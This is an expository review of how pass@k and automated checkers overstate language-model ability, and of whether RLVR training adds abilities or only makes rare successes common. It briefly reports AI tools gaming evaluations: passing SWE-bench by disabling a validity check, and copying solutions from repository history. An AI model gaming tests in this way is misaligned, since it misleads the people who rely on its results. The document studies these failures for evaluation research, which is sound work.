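Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined rarer successes in a base model and a version trained by RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They read every solution with a right answer on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

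These checks show that some rare successes rest on valid reasoning, but the samples are too small to give precise rates. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, 24 of 25 would be compatible with a true share as low as 82%, and 5 of 6 with a true share as low as 42% (both at one-sided 95% confidence). A difference of one problem between the two models is not meaningful.

Finding one valid solution per problem also doesn't show how often the model reaches the answer by sound reasoning. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of attempts but reasons soundly in only 0.5%. With enough attempts, the problem would pass the hand check, but pass@50 would be 64% when scored on answers and 22% when scored on sound solutions.

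The difference between Pythia and Llama is what we would expect if both models guessed right answers at about the same rate. If an attempt reaches the right answer by sound reasoning with probability s and by unsound reasoning with probability g, then sound reasoning accounts for s/(s + g) of the right answers. When g is 1%, that share is 98% for a model with s = 50% and 9% for a model with s = 0.1%.

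*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when human graders checked answers from Llama and Qwen models on three benchmarks. The share of right answers that had flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks, and much higher among the right answers counted by pass@k than among those a scoring model had selected. However, the graders counted missing steps as flaws, so some of these answers may not have been guesses. The study also didn't include newer models that write long chains of reasoning.

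### How rare successes get lost among false ones

Unit tests can accept wrong programs, just as an answer key can accept guesses. Let f be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong attempt, and suppose for now that it accepts every correct one. Out of N attempts at a problem, it accepts about Np correct attempts and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are truly correct is therefore

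p / [p + (1 − p)f].

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, about 9% of accepted answers are correct. In 100,000 attempts, the checker would accept about 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones. Doubling the number of attempts doubles both figures and leaves the percentage unchanged.

| Success probability p | Correct share, f = 0.1 | Correct share, f = 0.01 | Correct share, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
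| 0.1 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

A checker that is good enough for single attempts at easy problems can therefore be almost useless for finding rare successes. It also inflates coverage. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, the checker accepts at least one of 100 attempts 67% of the time, although the true pass@100 is only 9.5%. If the model could never solve the problem, its measured pass@100 would still be 63%.

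Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for programming because passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible. That is true of random text, but a wrong program can still pass if it handles the ordinary cases and fails only on an unusual one that nobody tested. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed HumanEval's tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed further tests that included decimals.

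### Why later successes are less trustworthy

Stroebl and colleagues studied what happens when a user keeps sampling until an attempt passes a checker. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ to decide whether the accepted programs were correct. They did the same with MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. This follows from the formula even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a model with a lower p writes fewer correct programs and more wrong ones. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no amount of sampling lets the weak model match the strong one. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

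They also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. This happens even though the formula does not depend on N, because the problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, with a low p.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B make this easy to calculate. In a simplified model, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs:

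| Attempt | Easy problems among those left | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program | Correct share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does ten times as much harm, the user should not make any. In the actual experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown.

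These results depend on the tests, and much of the effect came from problems whose tests were particularly weak. The best number of attempts also varied between models. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose only gradually, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify.

### Wrong repairs that pass real software tests

Tests for real software projects also miss errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three AI tools' repairs that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the fault. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the accepted repairs failed.

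They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each accepted repair and the human one. These tests found different behavior in 29.6% of the accepted repairs. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these repairs by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. In one case, a program was rejecting valid points because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The AI tool switched off the check in that situation, so the program then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

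Altogether, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of accepted repairs were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The tools passed on about 58% of the faults, so roughly one wrong repair in eight must have been accepted. If f were also one in eight for a fault that a model repairs correctly in 1% of attempts, only about 7% of the accepted repairs for that fault would be correct. Because f varies between faults, this is only a rough guide to what happens over hundreds of attempts.

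Human reviewers apply a stricter standard than the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of the rejected repairs had faulty core functions or broke other code, but others only had poor style, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many repairs were wrong. METR also notes that the models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would.

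### Checkers that reject right answers

Checkers also reject some correct attempts. If a checker rejects a share r of them, the measured success probability falls from p to p(1 − r), leaving aside wrong attempts that it accepts. With r = 0.9, a model needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same measured coverage. With r = 1, measured coverage stays at zero no matter how capable the model is.

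Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems (11.3%) had inconsistent tests, where the same repair could pass on one run and fail on the next. In 30 of these problems, even the benchmark's own reference repair got inconsistent results. The researchers ran these tests 11 times and took the majority result. Leaving the problems out hardly changed the coverage curve.

CodeContests had a more serious fault, because 35 of the 122 problems with listed Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where the number must be positive. On these problems, extra attempts give a model more chances to produce the particular output that the tests accept.

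Repeated failures can help find such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 of the 500 in the benchmark. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned.

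METR's reviewers found far fewer wrongful rejections in their sample, where a valid repair failed the tests in only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a wrongful rejection rate of 15%.

A model that passes a faulty test may have seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Such a success reflects memory of the project, which the tests can't distinguish from skill at repairing it.

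### Possible remedies and their limits

Reporting a guessing baseline beside pass@k takes little effort and shows whether a benchmark suits large numbers of attempts. But the baseline can't show which of a model's right answers were guesses, and it is hard to construct for programs or long texts, where nobody can list the likely answers.

More tests lower f, but they can also introduce errors. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks in which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because of a bug in how the software compared large numbers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject correct code, and others let incomplete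 repairs pass. Human reviewers most often chose letting incomplete repairs pass as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

Better tests don't stop a model from copying a solution it finds in its working files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

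A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to f = 0. But someone must first translate the problem into a formal language, which Wang, Yang and colleagues describe as a significant challenge. If the translation is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

Grading the reasoning as well as the answer works when a written solution exists and a competent person has time to read it. Language models could do this more cheaply, but even GPT-4o was poor at spotting right answers with flawed reasoning in tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues. Newer models may do better. Experts are not fully consistent either. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human-written repairs that their projects had already adopted.

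An imperfect grader can still help if its mistakes differ from the checker's. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, a grader that passed every correct attempt and one in ten of the wrong ones would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 9% to 50%. The gain would be smaller if the errors that the checker missed were also the hardest for the grader to notice.

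## Whether training adds abilities or makes rare successes common

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts may solve it in 80% after further training. Its pass@1 rises, but it could already find the answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than make such rare successes common.

### What pass@k was meant to test

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores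 less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing directly from that problem.

A higher pass@1 after training could come from new abilities or from more frequent use of old ones. Pass@k at large k seemed to distinguish the two. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model misses even in hundreds of attempts, and so keep its lead as k grows. If training only shifts probability towards solutions the starting model already produces, the starting model should catch up as k grows.

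### The crossovers reported in 2025

Yue and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each model with a version that other researchers had trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems using GRPO. They gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

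The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B starting model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, were nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models with one attempt but also fell behind with more. Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

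They also trained models themselves with six RLVR algorithms. On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, each trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so most of the starting model's rare successes had not become common.

To test whether the trained models' solutions were new, the researchers measured perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token), which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. They took a trained model's answers to two AIME 2024 problems, 16 per problem. The starting model's perplexities for these answers were in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so it could plausibly have written them.

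Two problems are very little evidence for a general claim about reasoning. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so small differences compound over a long answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a rise in perplexity from 1.20 to 1.21 makes the whole text about 4,000 times less probable. The measurement shows that the trained model's answers have low perplexity under the starting model, but not how often the starting model would produce a correct answer.

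Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its starting model at every k they tested. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when training brings in solutions from outside. They concluded that RLVR, which has no such source, remains limited by what the starting model can already do.

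### Counting only sound reasoning

Some of the starting model's successes at large k could be guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right. They argue that RLVR improves reasoning in ways that ordinary pass@k does not measure.

Scoring pass@k on sound solutions instead of final answers can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a starting model gives the right answer in 2% of attempts but reasons soundly in only 0.1%, while the trained model gives the right answer in 1% and reasons soundly in 0.8%. The starting model has the higher pass@100 when scored on answers (87% versus 63%), but the trained model has the higher pass@100 when scored on sound solutions (about 55% versus 10%).

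The hand checks by Yue and colleagues make it unlikely that guessing explains all of the results, and the crossovers in programming are also hard to explain by guessing. But the checks did not show how often the reasoning was sound, so guessing may still explain some of the results on mathematics benchmarks with easily guessed answers.

### Training for longer

*ProRL* (2025) argues that RLVR had looked limited because the training was too short, and that prolonged training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems. The model scored 11.4 percentage points higher than its starting model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points lower with 128, so prolonged training had not prevented a crossover in competition mathematics. The result does not show whether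 prolonged training expands coverage on less familiar tasks, where the starting model has fewer successes to lose.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the two kinds of task might differ. They trained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then trained it further with GRPO. Coverage shrank, but not when GRPO started from a network with random parameters. Further training on the rare classes raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. If language models behave similarly, long training should help most in areas where they have little to forget. However, sorting images into a few classes is very different from mathematical reasoning.

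### Problems gained and problems lost

A trained model may solve some problems that its starting model never solved and still have lower coverage, because it no longer solves a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured these gains and losses separately by following individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH.

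The starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 test problems. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once in 256 new attempts. By the end of training, after 20 passes, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

Many of the gains could be luck. If a model solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average, it has a 43% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Such a problem can seem newly solvable even if training changed nothing. Only three of the 70 early gains had five or more successes. One of the 38 problems gained by the end had at least ten successes, which would happen less than once in a thousand cases if the success probability had not changed.

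If training had changed nothing, the model would have gained and lost about the same number of problems on average, because the two sets of 256 attempts would be interchangeable. Instead, it lost four times as many as it gained. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that training made some solutions much rarer, but weak evidence that it created new ones.

Yuan and colleagues blame continued training on problems that the model already solves. The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success probability p is

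k(1 − p)^(k−1),

which is the gain in pass@k from a small increase in p. At p = 1/8 and k = 256 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. A model that gets one of eight training attempts right will probably solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway, so more training on it can hardly raise pass@256, though it can still change how the model handles other problems. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

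Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, the training rule gave failed attempts a negative score even when the whole group failed. The updates therefore made the sampled wrong answers less probable and left more probability for other answers, including right ones.

This result doesn't require new abilities either. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of never solving it in eight. The model could probably already solve many of the problems in this training set occasionally.

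The experiment does show that training need not reduce coverage. Yuan and colleagues built a method that trains only on problems with at most three successes in eight attempts and gives most of the weight to those with none. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that gain is only three problems in a single training run.

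### When a crossover is more than chance

Two coverage curves can also cross because of which problems a benchmark happens to include. Separate error bars at each k don't rule this out, because the estimates at neighboring values of k use the same attempts and tend to err in the same direction.

Yang therefore works with the difference between the two models' pass@k on each problem. The method recalculates the average difference 4,000 times with random weights on the problems, using the same weight for a problem at every k. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

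Yang applied this criterion to nine public RLVR models and their starting models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Four of the trained models came from the study by Yue and colleagues. The curves of all four crossed those of their starting models, after 25 to 74 attempts. Of these four, only Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion, and it did so narrowly, because the upper edge of its band fell below zero only from k = 114 and by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the nine models showed a significant crossover after correction for the number of models tested.

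These results do not refute the earlier study. At k = 128, estimated coverage fell by 1.7 to 2.5 points after training for the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The test would also have missed many real crossovers. For ProRL with a 16,000-token limit, Yang calculated only a 14% chance of detecting a crossover of the estimated size. The problems also differed from those in the earlier study and did not include Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the nine-point gap.

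Adding problems would help more than making further attempts at the same ones. For another model in the study, about a million attempts in total would give an 88% chance of detecting a loss if spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% if spread over 1,000.

### Crossovers that depend on the token limit

Starting models often write longer answers than trained ones, so a tight token limit tends to penalize the starting model more. Yang measured the effect on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, using the same 1,000 problems each time:

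| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) |

Only the crossover at 32,000 tokens met the criterion. No crossover appeared at 8,000 tokens. More than half of the trained model's single-attempt lead disappeared when both models could use more tokens, so much of its apparent advantage in mathematics came from finishing within the token limit.

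A token limit can also bias the comparison against trained models. In programming tests with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 50% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with between 61% and 82% for two trained models. Both trained models then scored below the starting model at every k, although they had scored higher with one attempt at a limit of 8,000. A comparison of coverage before and after training means little without the token limit and the share of answers each model failed to finish.

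For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected the 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training data, and gave each model 128 attempts per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens. In the table, lost problems are those that the starting model solved at least once but the trained model never did. Gained problems are the reverse, and their number follows from the published coverage figures.

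| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5B models met the criterion, with a first loss between about 11 and 63 attempts. Neither 7B model showed a statistically supported loss. Crossovers therefore occur in some models but are not a general result of RLVR. The larger models also had different developers and training data, so the table doesn't show that size caused the difference.

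The trained 1.5B models never gave a right answer to the 33 lost problems, so grading their reasoning could not credit them with any of these. If all their gains came from sound reasoning, about two thirds of the starting model's successes on the lost problems would have to be guesses for guessing to explain the whole gap.

### Equal difficulty before training, opposite results after

Problems that a model solves equally often before training can respond very differently to it. Yang found that the starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Luck can't explain this, because the 105 successes were split almost evenly between the two halves of the attempts (53 and 52).

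These two problems are enough to produce a crossover. The table shows their average pass@k, taking the measured rates as the true ones:

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 21% | 48% |
| 5 | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 50% |

Average success almost quadruples, but the starting model has higher coverage from the sixth attempt on. If training had raised the success rate on both problems to the new average of 41%, coverage would have been higher than the starting model's at every k. Coverage at large k falls when training helps problems unequally and pushes the success rate on a few close to zero.

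Yang found this pattern in all the models tested and traced the crossovers to the 2–3% of problems that the trained model no longer solved. Removing these problems makes the crossovers disappear, but at k = 128 it had to, because they account for every loss by definition. A better test removed an equal number of the problems that the starting model solved least often, chosen without using the results after training. The crossovers remained, so general difficulty does not explain them.

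Some of the apparent losses are due to chance. The starting model had solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR failed every attempt on 59% of these and ProRL on 44%, while a model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would fail every attempt on 37%. In an earlier test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens, Yang gave the model 4,352 attempts at each of 22 lost problems, and it solved nine at least once.

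The other 13 stayed at zero. Over 99% of the attempts at lost problems ended normally with a final answer, so the token limit did not cause these failures. In the 32,000-token tests, a single wrong answer accounted for more than half of the attempts at these problems, compared with 32% on problems that were equally hard before training but that the trained model still solved. In half the cases, that answer had already been the starting model's most common error. On one olympiad problem with the answer 179/250, the trained model worked out a necessary correction, then abandoned it and gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

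Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine such problems. With the first 128 tokens, the model never answered correctly. With 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it answered correctly in 17% of attempts and still failed every time on five of the nine.

### A controlled comparison up to 4,096 attempts

Published models differ in training data and length of training as well as method, so Yang compared methods more directly by training several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using a pool of 8,000 problems. Four versions used GRPO with different group sizes or penalties for moving away from the starting model. A fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, on the 1,405 problems that came with reference solutions.

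Yang tested all the models on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at each and another 4,096 at the 700 hardest. GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 percentage points, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 12. All four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, and at k = 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The fine-tuned model never fell behind the starting model and solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096.

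The GRPO losses are small. Only the version with groups of eight met the criterion for a crossover, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four versions included zero. The fine-tuned model's lead was statistically supported at every k. This agrees with the earlier distillation result, since the fine-tuned model had learned from written solutions.

GRPO also reduced the variety of answers more than fine-tuning did. The starting model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem in 256 attempts. Fine-tuning reduced this to 8.6 and GRPO to about four. The share of attempts giving the most common answer rose from 51% to 69% with fine-tuning and to between 83% and 85% with GRPO.

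This loss of diversity does no harm when the model's most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, the model loses the varied attempts that used to succeed occasionally. Raising the temperature restores only some of them. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as its starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

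### Why rare solutions disappear

In an idealized form of RLVR, no solution would get lost. If training could weigh every possible attempt exactly, it would multiply the odds of success on each problem by the same factor:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^β × p / (1 − p),

where p and p′ are the success probabilities before and after training and β sets how strongly rewards count. With β = 3, a problem with p = 0.01 would rise to about 17%. A problem with p = 0 would stay at zero. Training would make every rare success more common and add nothing else, and coverage would never fall.

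*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses this formula to argue that the losses come from training on small groups of attempts. If p = 0.01, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time, and the problem then provides no direct training signal for GRPO. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and may make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou expects the damage mainly on problems with p between about 0.2% and 10%, which the starting model can solve with repeated attempts but seldom solves in a small group. Keeping the model close to its starting point on problems with no success in eight attempts improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with plain GRPO.

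Zhou's simplest model assumes that training raises the success rate on problems that start above a certain p and lowers it on those that start below. Yang's pair of AIME problems contradicts this, since both started with the same measured rate but had different outcomes. They may differ because the failures on one were concentrated on a single wrong answer. Some forms of RLVR favor answers that were already common, which puts a problem at more risk when most of its failures share one wrong answer than when they are scattered.

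### Conditions that produce or prevent a crossover

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, uses a model in which problems share solution strategies to derive conditions for a crossover. Before each attempt, the language model samples strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The probability of solving x is the sum of w_j × q_xj over all strategies. Training multiplies each w_j by exp(τ f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate across all problems and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

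Suppose that strategy A always solves 80% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise scores 74% with one attempt and about 98% with twenty. With τ = 4, training raises A's share to 99%. The single-attempt score rises to 79%, but coverage with twenty attempts drops to about 84% because the model now tries B in only 1% of attempts.

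Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success probability on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, a crossover is certain. If a strategy that gains probability can also solve the hardest problems, coverage at large k need not fall. If one strategy is at least as good as all others on every problem, training can favor it without lowering the success probability on any problem.

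The paper's title, which continues "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore stronger than its theorem. The pass@k loss follows from the assumption about specialized strategies, which Liu checked on simulated cases and compared with published curves for one language model. The proof also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show that real training never creates a new one. It is useful for identifying when to expect losses, which is only when the hardest problems depend on approaches that are less useful elsewhere.

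Training on a teacher's solutions can change which solutions a model can reach. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on teacher solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

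The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three benchmarks, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed only 38 that they had solved before.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show that RLVR alone adds abilities, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ones. Some gains may also reflect better formatting or shorter answers. One of the starting models in Cai and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt. In Yang's tests, a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 60% on competition problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The low starting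 scores in Cai's study therefore probably understate what those models could do.

### What a starting model's rare successes predict

A rare success can guide RLVR only if it occurs during training. In the set-up used by Yuan and colleagues, each problem gets 160 attempts, eight in each of 20 passes. The chance of at least one success in those attempts would be 80% if p, the chance of success per attempt, stayed at 1%, but only 15% if it stayed at 0.1%. Ordinary RLVR is therefore much more likely to build on a success that an evaluator finds in 100 attempts than on one that takes thousands.

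Even then, success may not become common. Yang's starting model solved some problems once in 128 attempts. After training, the problems that the models still solved typically reached seven successes, a rate of about 5%. The rest fell to zero, and the starting success rate alone could not predict which. The starting model's wrong answers might help predict this, because if one error dominates, training may reinforce it. None of these studies tested whether that pattern predicts the outcome for individual problems.

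A long run of failures also doesn't set a firm limit on what training can achieve. Distillation and fine-tuning on written solutions raised coverage, and RLVR alone may occasionally do so. The starting model's pass@256 is a useful estimate of the share of problems for which short RLVR training can find correct answers to reinforce, but the trained model may exceed it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on mathematics and code. Yang's controlled GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, and tasks in which an agent uses tools over many steps remain untested. Larger models trained for longer on more varied tasks could gain more new solutions or lose more old ones.

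## When a rare success shows that a model can do something

Training can turn a rare success into a common one, but evaluators usually have to judge a model as it is. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, can it solve that problem? Harding and Sharadin (2024) observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that people constantly discuss what models can do without examining what such claims mean.

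### From one success to an ability

The argument from a rare success to an ability runs as follows:

1. A checker accepted at least one of k attempts at a problem.
2. The accepted attempt is correct.
3. The model got there by working on the problem, and did not guess or recall the answer.
4. The model would succeed again, on this problem and on similar ones.
5. The model therefore has the ability to solve problems of this kind.

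Faulty checkers undermine step 2, and easily guessed answers undermine step 3. One objection to step 4 is that a model that has just solved a problem must have been able to solve it. Harding and Sharadin reply that "can" has more than one sense. A batter who has just hit a home run was able to hit one in those circumstances, but "she can hit home runs" is also a claim about other pitches.

Sometimes only the narrow sense matters. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the open Erdős problems in only one of three tries each, and mathematicians have those proofs even if later tries fail. Forecasting how Astra will do on other problems requires the broader sense.

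### The infinite monkey objection

A model can have some chance of succeeding at a task without having the ability to do it. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every correct proof. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal chances. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real model produces, yet it has hardly any abilities. In practice, many set-ups never pick the least probable tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but the objection still applies to the texts that remain possible.

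One reply is to limit k to a number of attempts that someone could really make. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, UNIFORM writes a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts, far more than anyone could run. The limit works less well for short answers, since UNIFORM has an 18% chance of producing a correct single-token answer within 10,000 attempts. A practical limit also depends on the price of computation, so a model would gain abilities whenever chips became cheaper. That makes sense for a user who wants to know what a given budget will buy, but it is an odd way to describe the model itself.

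Comparing the model with chance avoids this problem. The evidence for an ability depends on how far the model's success probability p exceeds b, the success probability of a guesser that ignores the question. A success rate of one in 1,000 is far above chance if the answer is a particular 20-token text, but random guessing would do as well if the answer is a whole number below 1,000.

A model can beat chance by a wide margin because it memorized the answer, so the evaluator should also change the problem and see whether the model still succeeds. This takes many attempts when successes are rare. At p = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The evaluator can spread them over ten variants of the problem, with 300 attempts at each, but will then expect only about three successes in total. Those can show that the original success was not tied to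 one exact problem, but they are too few to show which variants the model can solve.

### How much of the work selection does

When a checker picks the one correct attempt out of a thousand, some of the information in the final answer comes from the checker. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. If an attempt is correct with probability p, picking out a correct one supplies log2(1/p) bits. For p = 0.001 this is about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024.

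The guesser's success probability b makes it possible to divide up the credit:

log2(1/b) = log2(p/b) + log2(1/p).

The left side is the amount of selection a blind guesser would need. The last term is the amount the model still needs, and the term before it is the reduction that comes from the model doing better than the guesser.

| Task | Guesser's chance b | Model's chance p | Bits from the model | Bits from selection |
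|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1/1,000 | 1/8 | 7 | 3 |
| One particular 20-token text | about 10^−94 | 1/1,000 | 302 | 10 |

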